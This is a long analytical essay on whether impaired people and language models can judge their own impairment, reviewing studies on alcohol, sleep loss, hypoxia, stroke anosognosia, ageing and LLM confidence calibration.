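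Lowrie and Brownlow suggest that people have better insight after losing sleep than after drinking, because the volunteers lowered their ratings by 2.16 points after the sleepless night and by 1.86 after the wine. But that comparison doesn't account for their driving, which also worsened more after the sleepless night. Their combined score for driving errors rose by 3.47 points, compared with 2.22 after the wine. For each extra point of measured impairment, the volunteers lowered their ratings by 0.62 points after the sleepless night and by 0.84 after the wine, so if anything, they allowed for more of the impairment after drinking.

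That calculation doesn't prove that drinkers have better insight either. The rating scale stops at 1, so very impaired people have less room to lower their ratings. The step from 5 to 4 also may not mean the same as the step from 3 to 2. The experimenters didn't randomise the order of the conditions, and they couldn't hide a sleepless night from the volunteers, so we can't separate what the volunteers felt from what they believed a sleepless night does to driving.

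Coffee made the sleepless volunteers more confident but did not improve their driving. After a cup containing 60 to 85 mg of caffeine, their average self-rating rose from 2.5 to 3.4, while their driving got slightly worse, possibly because they were tired of being tested. Assuming a normal curve again, the share who rated themselves 4 or 5 rose from about 14% to about 46%. Nearly all of the rested volunteers would have rated themselves that highly. By these rough estimates, rested volunteers were about seven times as likely as sleepless ones to rate themselves 4 or 5 before the sleepless ones drank coffee, but only about twice as likely afterward.

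The coffee made the volunteers feel less sleepy, but this may be partly because they expected it to work. Without a decaffeinated comparison, we can't tell how much that mattered. A tired driver who stops for coffee and sets off again when he feels better is relying on a feeling that the coffee has changed more than it has changed his driving.

In *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025) studied a larger group with milder impairment. Of 182 healthy adults, half stayed awake all night and half slept normally. The next day, everyone took five short tests on a phone, three times each. The tests covered simple attention, arithmetic, memory for words, memory for positions on a grid, and the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's letters even when the word names a different colour, such as "green" in red letters.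 After each test, they rated how well they had done from 1 to 9.

The sleepless group did slightly worse on most of the tests. In the morning, their typical reaction time on the attention test was 503 milliseconds, compared with 474 for the rested group. They also rated themselves lower, with 51% of their ratings at or above the overall median, compared with 68% in the rested group. A rating that high was therefore only 1.3 times as likely from a rested person as from a sleepless one, so it is very weak evidence that someone is rested. If the argument for believing the drinker is right, the evidence should be weak when impairment is mild, so this result doesn't count against it.

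Sundelin and colleagues also checked whether each rating fell on the same side of the median as the person's actual result. It did in 55% of cases in the sleep-deprived group and 59% in the rested group, when guessing would give about 50%. They put the chance that sleep loss had reduced accuracy by more than 10 percentage points at under 1%. But we can't conclude that people keep their insight after a night without sleep, because the rested group had hardly any. Sundelin and colleagues suggest that the ratings may have been too inaccurate to get much worse.

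On the grid test, the sleepless group rated themselves lower than the rested group did, although both groups typically got 80% of the answers right. Only 45% of the sleepless group's ratings were at or above the median, compared with 63% of the rested group's. This suggests that their lower ratings came from general pessimism, which lowers the miss rate but also produces more false alarms. Perhaps the test felt harder to them, or perhaps they assumed that anyone who had missed a night's sleep must have done badly.

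### Weeks of short nights

After two weeks of short nights, how sleepy people feel is a poor guide to how well they perform. Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) studied 48 healthy adults in a laboratory. Some spent 4, 6 or 8 hours in bed each night for 14 nights, and others went three nights without sleep. The experimenters repeatedly tested their performance and asked how sleepy they felt.

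The people who had 4 or 6 hours in bed got steadily worse on every task, and those who had 4 hours declined more. By the end, they were as impaired as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. But their sleepiness ratings rose over the first few days and then hardly changed, and didn't clearly differ between the 4-hour and 6-hour groups.

Van Dongen and colleagues found that lapses of attention increased almost in proportion to the total time that people had been awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who sleeps for 4 hours a night is awake for 20, so she adds about 4.2 hours to that total every day, or 58 hours over two weeks. Someone who sleeps for 6 hours adds about 30 over two weeks. According to HealthDay's *When You Don't Snooze, You Lose*, people who slept enough had at most one lapse in a ten-minute reaction test, while people who didn't had up to 16. But people on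 short nights rated their sleepiness much the same at the end of the second week as at the end of the first, although they were having more lapses.

This pattern would make the argument for believing the drinker fail. Reports of sleepiness would still help distinguish people on short nights from people sleeping properly, but they would hardly help distinguish mild from severe impairment, because the answers were so similar at both levels. If a nurse on her tenth short night says she is only a bit tired, her manager can't take that as a sign that she is only a bit impaired.

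The evidence is indirect, however, because feeling sleepy isn't the same as performing badly. A person may feel only slightly sleepy and still notice that she keeps reacting too late. Van Dongen and colleagues inferred from the sleepiness ratings that people were largely unaware of their decline. That is plausible, but the ratings don't show how many people thought they were performing normally. Van Dongen made a stronger claim to HealthDay, saying that people on 4 or 6 hours of sleep came to underestimate how impaired they were, while those who had been awake for 88 hours were very aware that they weren't at their best.

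Sundelin and colleagues describe an experiment by Boardman and colleagues that gives more direct evidence. The experiment used the same task to measure how well people noticed their own errors after one sleepless night and after three shortened nights. People noticed fewer of their errors after the shortened nights, but after the sleepless night they noticed errors about as well as people who had slept.

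The experiments on sleep conflict less than they seem to. After one sleepless night, people feel very sleepy and lower their ratings of themselves, though not very precisely. Over weeks of short nights, they get used to being sleepy while their performance keeps declining. In a review, Goel, Rao and colleagues likewise conclude that the effects of long-term sleep restriction can become severe without people being fully aware of them. But in an earlier one-week experiment, sleepiness and performance worsened at about the same pace.

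*Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* (Kayser, Puig and Estepp, 2022) reports that some researchers think the brain adapts to short nights in a way that stabilises performance but slows recovery. One good night can be enough to restore performance after a sleepless night, but it takes several good nights after a long period of short ones. Someone who feels refreshed after her first proper night's sleep may therefore wrongly believe she has recovered.

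People who sleep too little for many nights may also lose track of what normal feels like. Someone who has been awake all night can compare how she feels now with how she felt yesterday, but after ten short nights, she felt much the same yesterday. A doctor who hasn't slept for 36 hours may therefore be better able to judge her own impairment than an equally impaired colleague who has slept five hours a night for a month. She can also count the hours since she last slept, while the colleague may not think of five hours a night as unusual.

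### Low oxygen

Elga's hypoxic pilot is the standard philosophical example of someone who can't tell that he is impaired, but there is much less experimental evidence on low oxygen than on alcohol or lost sleep. Researchers can reduce a volunteer's oxygen by lowering the air pressure in an altitude chamber or by having him breathe a low-oxygen gas mixture at ground level.

High altitude impairs thinking. According to the review *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting*, experiments at simulated altitudes of about 8,000 to 15,000 feet have had mixed results. But in experiments at roughly 12,500 to 24,600 feet, people consistently made more memory errors and were more easily distracted.

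Whether people appear impaired can depend on what the experimenters measure. In *Hypoxia awareness and symptom dynamics under aviation-related simulated exposure*, people breathed air with 9% oxygen, equivalent to an altitude of 20,300 feet, and showed no measurable impairment on the Stroop task or on a task that involved mentally rotating shapes. The tasks were mainly meant to keep them mentally busy, and were scored on accuracy. In an earlier experiment, experienced military pilots at a simulated 15,000 feet reacted more slowly but answered as accurately as before. A pilot who said he was thinking as well as usual would have been right about his accuracy but wrong about his speed.

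Air forces train aircrew in altitude chambers to recognise their own symptoms. *Comparison of hypobaric hypoxia symptoms* describes refresher sessions at 25,000 feet, in which military aircrew filled in a questionnaire about symptoms such as dizziness, poor concentration and impaired thinking. The answers can show that people noticed symptoms, but a person who ticks "dizziness" may still believe he can fly. To find out how many people were impaired without noticing, researchers would also have to test how well they were thinking.

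The training may help a great deal. *Contributions of Hypoxia-Awareness Training to the Familiarization of Personal Symptoms* reports that in an analysis of hypoxia incidents in US Air Force flights, 3.8% of the 606 aircrew with chamber training lost consciousness, compared with 94% of the 50 without it. The difference is so large that it may partly reflect which incidents were recorded, since an untrained passenger who felt odd, put on a mask and recovered might never have reported it. Even some trained aircrew realized they were hypoxic only when they made a routine check of the oxygen system.

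These results aren't enough to calculate a miss rate for hypoxia, let alone show whether it rises or falls as people get less oxygen. A pilot could plausibly feel unusually sure of himself while his thinking fails, but we can't tell from these results how common this is among hypoxic pilots.

### The conditions compared

The figures in the last column answer different questions, so a lower figure doesn't necessarily mean better insight.

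| Condition | Source | Performance | Self-report | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, up to 0.11% | Köchling and colleagues | Not tested, only breath alcohol | Guesses rose more slowly than alcohol levels | 4% to 15% thought they were under 0.05% |
| Alcohol, about 0.06% | Lowrie and Brownlow | Reactions 0.12 s slower | Ability to drive fell from 4.7 to 2.8 out of 5 | About 21% rated themselves 4 or 5 |
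| Cannabis, 1 hour 30 minutes after smoking | Marcotte and colleagues | 0.55 standard deviations worse than placebo | 68.6% would drive | At least 31% of impaired smokers would drive |
| Cannabis, 10 or 30 mg of THC | Hartley and colleagues | More weaving, slower reactions | Confidence fell with dose | Unknown |
| 24 hours awake | Lowrie and Brownlow | Reactions 0.63 s slower | Ability to drive fell from 4.7 to 2.5 out of 5 | About 14% rated themselves 4 or 5, and 46% after coffee |
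| One sleepless night | Sundelin and colleagues | Slightly worse on most tests | Ratings somewhat lower | Unknown |
| 14 nights of 4 or 6 hours in bed | Van Dongen and colleagues | Steadily worse | Sleepiness rose, then levelled off | Unknown |
| Low oxygen, equivalent to 20,300 feet | *Hypoxia awareness and symptom dynamics under aviation-related simulated exposure* | No measurable loss on two tasks | Symptoms | Unknown |

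The experiments are least informative about severe impairment, because ethics limits how far researchers can impair people. The German trial stopped at 0.11%, and staff could end a volunteer's drinking earlier if he became disoriented, slurred his words or lost his balance. Because of these precautions, the trial can't show whether a severely drunk person can still believe he is fine. The cannabis users in the American trial chose how much to smoke, so they didn't reach unusually high levels of intoxication. Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers get volunteers too drunk to stand and then ask whether they are fit to drive, so evidence about people in that state has to come from those who got that drunk on their own.

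## Observations of patients and of drivers outside the laboratory

A stroke can impair someone far more severely than any of these experiments did. Damage to the right half of the brain can paralyse the left arm and leg. Most patients know they are paralysed, but a patient with anosognosia says she can raise the arm, stand up or climb stairs. If a doctor asks her to clap, she may move only her right hand and then say she has clapped. The neurologist Babinski coined the word "anosognosia" in 1914 to describe two such patients (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025, *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*).

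A stroke patient with anosognosia for hemiplegia does not recognise her paralysis, even when she can't move her arm at all, the arm is right in front of her, and doctors and relatives keep telling her that it is paralysed. According to Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, such patients take less part in therapy, spend longer in rehabilitation and are more likely to fall.

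### How often patients miss their paralysis

Researchers have studied unawareness of paralysis more than most other kinds, partly because an examiner can see at once whether an arm moves. Clinicians usually score it by interview. On a scale that Bisiach and colleagues introduced in the 1980s, a patient scores 0 if she mentions the paralysis when a doctor asks what is wrong. She scores 1 if she mentions it only when the doctor asks about the strength of her limbs, 2 if she admits it only after an examination demonstrates it, and 3 if she never admits it.

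The miss rate depends heavily on which of these scores count as unawareness. Simioni and colleagues report estimates from 13% to 58% for patients with damage to the right half of the brain. When researchers don't count a score of 1, the estimates fall to between 10% and 32%. The stricter rule seems better because a patient in pain may know her arm is paralyzed but mention the pain first, as Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025) point out in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*. It is also closer to asking a driver whether he is impaired, since it counts only patients who deny the problem when asked directly.

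On a stroke ward, a patient's statement that their arms are fine is only moderately strong evidence that they are. Suppose half the patients have a paralysed arm, 10% to 32% of those deny it, and the patients without paralysis all truthfully say their arms are fine. Then between 9% and 24% of the patients who say their arms are fine have a paralysed arm.

Estimates also depend on when researchers ask, because unawareness usually fades within weeks. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* gives a range of 20% to 44%, depending on the time since the injury, and describes the condition as reversible within three months. Unawareness can also come and go within a conversation, and a patient may answer correctly and then deny the paralysis moments later. Asking again can therefore help, although Beccherle and colleagues warn that patients who repeat the same interview may learn the expected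 answers.

Interviews also leave out patients who can't speak or understand well enough to take part, which is common after damage to the left half of the brain. Simioni and colleagues describe a study by Cocchini and colleagues of 42 patients with such damage. The researchers excluded 22 of them from the interview and found that 2 of the other 20 (10%) were unaware of their paralysis. They also used a test with drawings of actions that need both hands or both feet. Patients marked on a scale how well they could do each action, and the researchers compared their answers with a caregiver's. The researchers excluded only 12 patients from this test and found that 12 of the other 30 (40%) were unaware.

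Part of that increase may come from the picture test's lower threshold for unawareness. A patient counts as mildly unaware if her total is about 4 points out of 36 more optimistic than her caregiver's, and some caregivers may be too pessimistic. Still, a miss rate based only on people who can hold a conversation could be badly wrong for those who can't.

Patients with equally severe paralysis can differ in whether they are aware of it. In *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021) studied 11 patients who were unaware of their paralysis and 15 who knew about it. In both groups, average left-arm strength was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 5.

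This can also be seen within one person. Before some epilepsy operations, doctors inject a barbiturate that briefly shuts down one half of the brain and weakens the opposite side of the body. Simioni and colleagues report that Gilmore and colleagues did this for both halves of the brain in eight patients. All eight remembered the weakness after the left half was shut down, but none was aware of it after the right half was. Later studies found a smaller difference, with 66% to 94% of patients unaware of the weakness after the right half was shut down and 59% to 86% after the left. Some of these patients may have noticed the weakness at the time and then forgotten it, since the drug could also have affected their memory.

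So how often patients fail to notice that an arm is paralysed depends on which part of the brain has stopped working, as well as on how weak the arm is. This is a problem for the argument for believing the drinker, which assumes that people notice impairment because it is severe, but it doesn't refute that argument. A refutation would need evidence that patients with slight weakness notice it at least as often as paralysed patients notice their paralysis, and many of the studies that Simioni and colleagues reviewed included only patients with complete paralysis.

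### Why patients don't notice

Neglect, a failure to attend to things on one side, usually the left, may contribute to anosognosia but doesn't seem to explain it fully. Many patients have both, and a patient who can't feel her arm and doesn't look at it has little evidence that it hasn't moved. But some patients with neglect know that they are paralysed, while others have anosognosia without neglect. Kim and colleagues also describe a patient whose neglect improved after treatment with prisms that shift the visual field, but who remained just as unaware of the paralysis.

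Another theory is that the patient's brain fails to compare the movement she intended with what happened. When a healthy person plans to lift her arm, her brain predicts what the movement will feel like and checks the prediction against the signals that come back. If they don't match, she notices that something went wrong. A patient whose stroke damaged this check but not the planning may experience the movement she planned as though it had happened.

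Some good evidence suggests that patients who are unaware of their paralysis still plan movements of the paralysed limb. Beccherle and colleagues describe an experiment in which Garbarini and colleagues asked such patients to draw lines with their healthy hand and circles with the paralysed one at the same time. The paralysed hand did not move, but the lines came out oval, as if the patient's brain were preparing to draw circles. In an earlier experiment that Kirsch and colleagues mention, patients felt their paralysed arm move when they planned to move it themselves, but not when they expected someone else to move it. Loss of feedback alone wouldn't explain that difference.

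Neither theory fully explains why a patient who has just failed to move her arm in front of a doctor still believes she can move it. Kirsch and colleagues think she may notice the failure without revising her general view of what she can do. They asked patients to rate from 0 to 10 how well they could do a two-handed task, such as putting on gloves or cutting a steak. The patients then tried it for up to a minute, rated how it had gone, and again rated how well they could do it. They did this once with the objects on their left and once with the objects on their right, and the correct rating was always 0.

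Most of the unaware patients recognised that they had failed, whichever side the objects were on. Most of them then raised their ratings again for the next attempt when the objects were on the left, but only three did when the objects were on the right. So the questions "how did that go?" and "could you do it?" can have very different miss rates in the same patient, even when asked less than a minute apart.

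Kirsch and colleagues describe the revision with a simple formula:

new forecast = old forecast + w × (rating of the attempt − old forecast)

Here w is the weight the patient gives to her latest attempt. If she forecast 8 and rated the attempt 0, a weight of 1 gives a new forecast of 0, a weight of 0.5 gives 4, and a weight of 0 gives 8. The researchers calculated the weight from patients' stated confidence in each rating and, separately, from the severity of their neglect. For objects on the left, the weights based on neglect predicted the new forecasts better. This suggests that inattention to the left makes patients discount failures there, even when they notice them. However, the result comes from 11 patients, and the confidence-based forecasts differed from the real ones by only slightly more than chance could explain.

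Patients may also offer ordinary excuses for their failures. *Visuospatial Neglect* describes patients who miss every target on the left of a page and, when asked why, say they were tired or the task was boring. A listener who hadn't watched the test might well accept these excuses.

### Watching oneself on video

Some patients realise that they are paralysed when they watch a video of themselves. In 2009, Fotopoulou and colleagues reported that a patient who saw such a recording regained awareness at once and kept it. Besharati and colleagues later reported similar recoveries in two more patients, one 15 days after the stroke and the other 89 days after, according to *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer’s Disease*. A fourth patient, whom Allum and colleagues described in 2024, improved dramatically and then relapsed.

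Four patients are too few to show how often this works, and doctors may be less likely to write up a patient who watched the video and noticed nothing. Unawareness also tends to fade by itself, but that can't easily explain why a patient would change her mind immediately after watching a video, especially if she was still unaware almost three months after her stroke.

If the theory about failed comparisons is right, video could help because someone watching a recording isn't trying to move her arm, so she has no predicted movement to mistake for a real one. She also sees herself from the outside. But video may not help everyone. Two of the three women in the experiment described earlier thought that another person's motionless arm was moving, and they might make the same mistake about a film of themselves.

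Patients also may not need to see themselves on video. The same review describes an experiment in which one group of psychotic patients watched recordings of their own acute episodes and another watched an actor playing someone with psychosis. Both groups became more aware of their symptoms.

Patients can regain awareness of their paralysis without any new evidence about the arm. Simioni and colleagues describe a patient whom Ronchi and colleagues treated with caloric stimulation, which stimulates the balance organ through the ear canal. The patient's score on the interview scale fell from 3, the worst score, to 0 and stayed there for two days. Some other patients deny their paralysis in words but act as though they know about it, so their actions may be a better guide to what they know than their words.

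### Memory loss and ageing

People with failing memories have to rely on those memories to judge how often they forget things, so dementia is an obvious place to check whether the miss rate rises with severity. Because dementia gets worse over years, researchers can in principle follow the same person from mild to severe impairment. They can ask the patient and a relative the same questions about the patient's memory, then compare both sets of answers with test scores.

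As with drinkers' guesses about their alcohol level, a widening gap between the patient's answers and the relative's wouldn't be enough to show that the miss rate rises. To show that, researchers would have to count the patients at each stage who say nothing is wrong.

Healthy people do considerably worse on tests of reasoning and mental speed as they age, but older people report no more everyday mistakes than younger people, and sometimes slightly fewer. De Winter, Dodou and Hancock (2015) examine this discrepancy in *On the paradoxical decrease of self-reported cognitive failures with age*. Most of their evidence comes from the Cognitive Failures Questionnaire, which asks people how often in the past six months they have made 25 kinds of mistake, such as dropping things or forgetting where they put a newspaper. In one sample of 1,826 people aged 16 to 85, total scores had a correlation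 of −0.18 with age. Some other studies found no relation.

Older people may miss some of their own mistakes. De Winter and colleagues describe a study by Harty and colleagues that compared people's scores on the questionnaire with scores from someone who knew them well, with 45 pairs in each age group.

| Age | Own score for mistakes | Score from someone who knew them |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 34 | 40.8 | 36.6 |
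| 66 to 90 | 41.0 | 47.9 |

If the acquaintances were right, the older people made more mistakes than the younger ones but reported about the same number. However, people may expect the old to be forgetful, and so remember an older friend's lapses better than a younger friend's.

De Winter and colleagues discuss several other explanations. Retired people may lead less demanding lives and have fewer appointments to forget, and they may make up for a poor memory by writing things down. If so, they really would make fewer mistakes. The total also combines opposite trends, since older people report fewer blunders but more trouble with names and memory. In a survey of 14,783 people, 9.7% of those aged 55 to 59 said they frequently had trouble remembering things, compared with 23.6% of those aged 80 to 84.

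People may also compare themselves with others their own age, who are declining too. In one study that de Winter and colleagues cite, people aged 46 to 89 overrated their memory compared with both their peers and 25-year-olds. Yet when asked to compare themselves with how they were at 25, 77% said they had got worse.

The explanation that matters most for the argument is that people forget their own memory failures. De Winter and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. If someone attempts N tasks and fails a fraction a of them, she has Na failures. If she also forgets the same fraction of those failures, she remembers Na(1 − a). With 100 tasks, a person who fails 10 remembers 9 failures, one who fails 50 remembers 25, and one who fails 90 remembers 9, so the most impaired person remembers as few failures as the least impaired.

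The model doesn't explain the puzzle about healthy people very well, because the number of remembered failures falls only once someone fails at more than half of what she attempts. De Winter and colleagues illustrate the model by setting the failure rate, in percent, equal to a person's age, so a 70-year-old fails at 70% of tasks, which is hard to believe if she is healthy. If real failure rates are mostly below half, the model implies that people should report more failures as they get worse.

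It is more plausible for advanced dementia, where it would make the miss rate rise with severity, which the argument for believing the drinker rules out. But this is only the model's prediction, and it assumes that patients judge their memory purely by the failures they remember. A patient could also work out that something is wrong because her daughter has taken over her bank account.

### The morning after

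Fernando, Buckland and colleagues (2018) studied people who might drive while still over the limit from the night before. For *Perceived driving safety and estimated blood alcohol concentration (BAC) the morning after*, they approached people aged 18 to 40 at an Australian music festival between 7 a.m. and noon. The 409 people in their analysis had typically had 12 drinks in the past 24 hours. The researchers asked them how safe they felt to drive, had them guess their alcohol level, and then gave them a breath test.

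| Measured alcohol level | People | Felt fairly or completely safe to drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 314 | 233 (74%) |
| 0.001 to 0.049 | 78 | 63 (81%) |
| 0.05 to 0.079 | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| 0.08 to 0.149 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| Above 0.15 | 2 or 3 | All |

The last row is uncertain because Fernando and colleagues list two people at that level but count three who felt safe.

Among people over 0.05, the limit for drivers with a full licence, the share who felt safe rises with the alcohol level. For the argument to hold, it would have to fall. But only about 15 people were over the limit. If we compare the 8 just over it with everyone at higher levels, a difference this large in this direction would turn up by chance about one time in five. So we shouldn't conclude that the miss rate rises, but the festival data give no evidence that it falls.

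Feeling safe to drive was also weak evidence of being under the limit. It was only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as common among people with no alcohol in their breath as among people over 0.05. People who felt unsafe with no alcohol left in their breath may have been right, since nobody tested their driving and they may have been too tired to drive. Among those who had slept less than five hours, 60% felt safe, compared with 85% of those who had slept eight hours or more.

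Many people overestimated their breath alcohol. Of the 62 who guessed they were at 0.05 or above, at least 46 must have been wrong, because at most 16 people in the whole sample had reached that level. Yet 28 of the 62 said they felt safe to drive.

Of the people who were planning to drive, 85 (41%) changed their plans after seeing their breath test result. Forty of them decided to leave later and 33 to leave earlier, so the test seems to have corrected too much caution nearly as often as too much confidence.

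The people who most needed the test may not have taken it. Fernando and colleagues didn't record how many refused, and they couldn't survey anyone who had already driven off. If half of the over-the-limit people who felt unsafe took part, but only a quarter of those who felt safe did, the survey would have found that a little over half felt safe when the true figure was about 70%.

Cannabis users can make the opposite mistake and feel affected when their driving seems normal. In *Driving by frequent cannabis users ‘the morning after’ last use*, Zakala, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 65 people who smoked at least four days a week to have a joint at home in the evening. They drove a simulator 12 to 15 hours later, as did 65 people who hadn't used cannabis for at least a month. The users drove no worse on any measure. They weaved slightly less (28 centimetres compared with 30.5), though this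 could have been chance. But they said they felt higher than the other group did, and after the drive they were more likely to say the drug had affected them.

These look like false alarms, and a miss rate can't be measured without clear impairment. Some of the users may also have reported feeling high because they thought the researchers expected it. Their ratings reached only about 30 out of 100, about what the same laboratory has seen from placebos.

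We can't be sure that the users were driving normally, however, because Zakala and colleagues compared them only with other people. To measure how well the users drove without cannabis, the researchers would have had to persuade them, most of whom smoked every day, to stop for several days. A user who drove better than average without cannabis could have lost some of that skill and still compared well with the control group. His feeling that the drug had affected his driving would then have been correct.

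## How well language models judge their own answers and abilities

An unaltered language model isn't impaired, because it is performing normally. But its performance varies greatly between questions and subjects, so researchers can check whether its confidence falls where its performance does. A wrong answer given with high confidence is the closest equivalent to a drunk driver saying "I am fine." A model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones when unaltered will probably struggle to notice damage too.

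### Ways of measuring a model's confidence

The oldest method measures a model's confidence using the probabilities it computes for each possible next token. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with "B" and gave that token a probability of 90%, researchers treat 90% as its confidence and check whether such answers are right about 90% of the time. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) traces this approach back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022).

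Token probabilities are misleading if the model writes out its reasoning first. Once it has written that the answer must be C, the token "C" is almost certain to come next, even if the reasoning was weak. Because of this, and because some companies don't reveal the probabilities, researchers often ask the model to state how likely its answer is to be right. They can also ask before it attempts the task, which is closer to asking a driver whether he is fit to drive. To avoid relying on the model's stated confidence, they can offer it a choice, such as whether to accept a paid job, where the best decision depends on how likely it is to succeed.

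### Easy and hard questions

Like people, models tend to be too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, the newest from 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident in their answers and got 79% right. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and mostly underconfident on science trivia.

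One set of questions varies the difficulty without changing the subject. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability is calculated from American life tables. For guesses that had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. The models' confidence rose by 46 percentage points while the real probability rose by 82. Drinkers' estimates of their alcohol level also rose too slowly as the real level increased. Both the models' confidence and the drinkers' estimates still carry some information because they move in the right direction.

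How informative a model's confidence is depends on the model. Michael and colleagues calculated how quickly overconfidence grew as questions got harder, on a scale where 0 means that confidence fully adjusts to the difficulty and 1 means that it doesn't adjust at all. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, scored 0.996. Its confidence averaged about 80% and barely changed with difficulty, so it was useless as a warning that the model was likely to be wrong. The six chat models, including Haiku, averaged 0.73, while the five reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.17.

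The reasoning models did well, but this task may overstate how well they judge their own answers, because the wording of the question shows that guessing within one year is harder than guessing within 20. When a model has learned a false fact, the wording of a question gives no similar sign that its answer is likely to be wrong.

Calibration is still a problem in newer models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to compare the stated confidence of 15 of the most capable models available. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a calibrated random baseline.

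Part of the overconfidence seems to come from the answer being the model's own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) identical answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. The models were up to 26% more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. Presenting a model's answer as the user's made the model's confidence more accurate without further training.

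### How often wrong answers come with high confidence

Even recent models have a very high miss rate for wrong answers. In *LADDER* (2026), Yin, Liang and colleagues had 18 models answer multiple-choice exam questions in 20 subjects and state their confidence in each answer. They report how often each model was wrong while more than 70% confident. Dividing that by the model's overall error rate gives the share of its errors that it made with more than 70% confidence.

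| Model | Answers right | Errors made with over 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8% | 96% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 90.7% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.0% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4% | 63% |

These figures limit how strongly a model's confidence can indicate that its answer is right. Even if Claude Opus 4.7 were more than 70% confident in all its right answers, such confidence would be only 1.6 times as likely with a right answer as with a wrong one. For GPT-5.4-mini, it would be at most 1.02 times as likely. If GPT-5.5 is more than 70% confident, the chance that its answer is right rises from 92.8% to at most 94.3%. Confident answers from these models are usually right almost entirely because the models' answers are usually right, whether confident or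 not.

A stricter threshold, such as 95%, might separate right from wrong answers better. The answer key may also contain mistakes, which matter more for a model that makes few errors. GPT-5.5 was marked wrong on about 7 answers in 100. If 3 of those answers were correct and the key was wrong, and the model was confident in all 3, its miss rate would fall from 78% to about 62%.

A well-calibrated model can still make confident errors. Claude Opus 4.7's calibration error was only about 2 points, yet it was confident in most of its wrong answers. A model that was right 90% of the time and 90% confident in every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help identify its errors. Calibration alone therefore doesn't ensure the benefit described in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which argues that, of two models that are both right 90%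 of the time, the better calibrated one is more useful because its confidence flags its errors.

### Subjects in which a model does badly

If the argument for believing the drinker is right, a model may fail to notice that it is slightly weak in a subject, but will usually notice if it is terrible. Yin and colleagues published figures that let us test this directly. The eight recent models in the table above each estimated their scores in ten academic subjects and ten types of puzzle, and answered 15 questions of each kind. That gives 160 pairs of estimated and actual scores, which we can group by actual score.

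| Actual score | Cases | Average actual score | Average self-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 100 | 91% | 83% |
| 50% to 79% | 45 | 67% | 80% |
| Below 50% | 15 | 32% | 82% |

The models' estimates of their own scores varied little, and none was below 56%. Whenever a model got fewer than half the questions right, it had expected to get at least half, a miss rate of 100%.

Fifteen questions is a small test, but bad luck can't explain much of this. A model whose true score was 80% would get fewer than half right only about once in 240 tries. The scoring is a more serious problem, because a program marks the puzzles by looking for the expected text in the model's answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored zero at sorting words into alphabetical order, but 100% on seven other types of puzzle. It may have sorted the words correctly but laid them out in a way the program didn't recognise, in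 which case it was wrong only about its score, not its ability.

The academic questions were multiple choice, which avoids most of that difficulty. All eight academic scores below 50% came from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, in subjects such as maths, physics and business. In those cases, the two models scored 37% on average but estimated 78%. In their other subjects, they scored 68% and estimated 82%. Their scores were therefore 31 points lower in the weak cases, but their self-estimates were only 4 points lower. These scores are surprisingly low for GPT-5.4, and its estimates may have been based on having more room to work through problems than the test allowed.

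Self-estimates are no better at separating strong models from weak ones. On the 20 original exam subjects, all nine models that got more than 90% right underestimated their scores, while seven of the other nine overestimated theirs. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, got about 61% right but estimated roughly 86%. Claude Opus 4.7 got about 90% right but estimated roughly 68%.

The same model's estimates can also vary widely in accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro underestimated its score on the original subjects by about 68 points, but its average estimate for the ten academic subjects was almost exactly right. It seems unlikely that both estimates came from a stable sense of its own ability.

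### Choices instead of statements

Ackerman distrusts models' statements about themselves because models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and their training rewards plausible answers. He borrowed a method from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but may decline a test when they are unsure. In his Delegate Game, a model first sees how well a teammate does on a set of questions. It then gets similar questions and either answers each one or hands it to the teammate, trying to get as many right as possible for the team. A model with some sense of its own uncertainty should hand over the questions it would get wrong.

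A model could also succeed by recognising which questions are hard for everybody. Ackerman therefore controlled for the topic, the question's length and, where available, human ratings of its difficulty. He tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 on four sets of questions. Even with these controls, many models delegated more on questions that they had got wrong in an earlier test. However, the highest correlation was 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all four sets. The newer and stronger models generally did better.

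A model may have a poor signal of its own uncertainty, or may fail to use a good one. To separate these possibilities, Ackerman compared each model's choices with how evenly it spread its token probabilities over the possible answers, a rough measure of its uncertainty. The correlation between the two reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. So some models act partly on an internal signal of confidence, but that signal separates right from wrong answers only poorly to moderately well.

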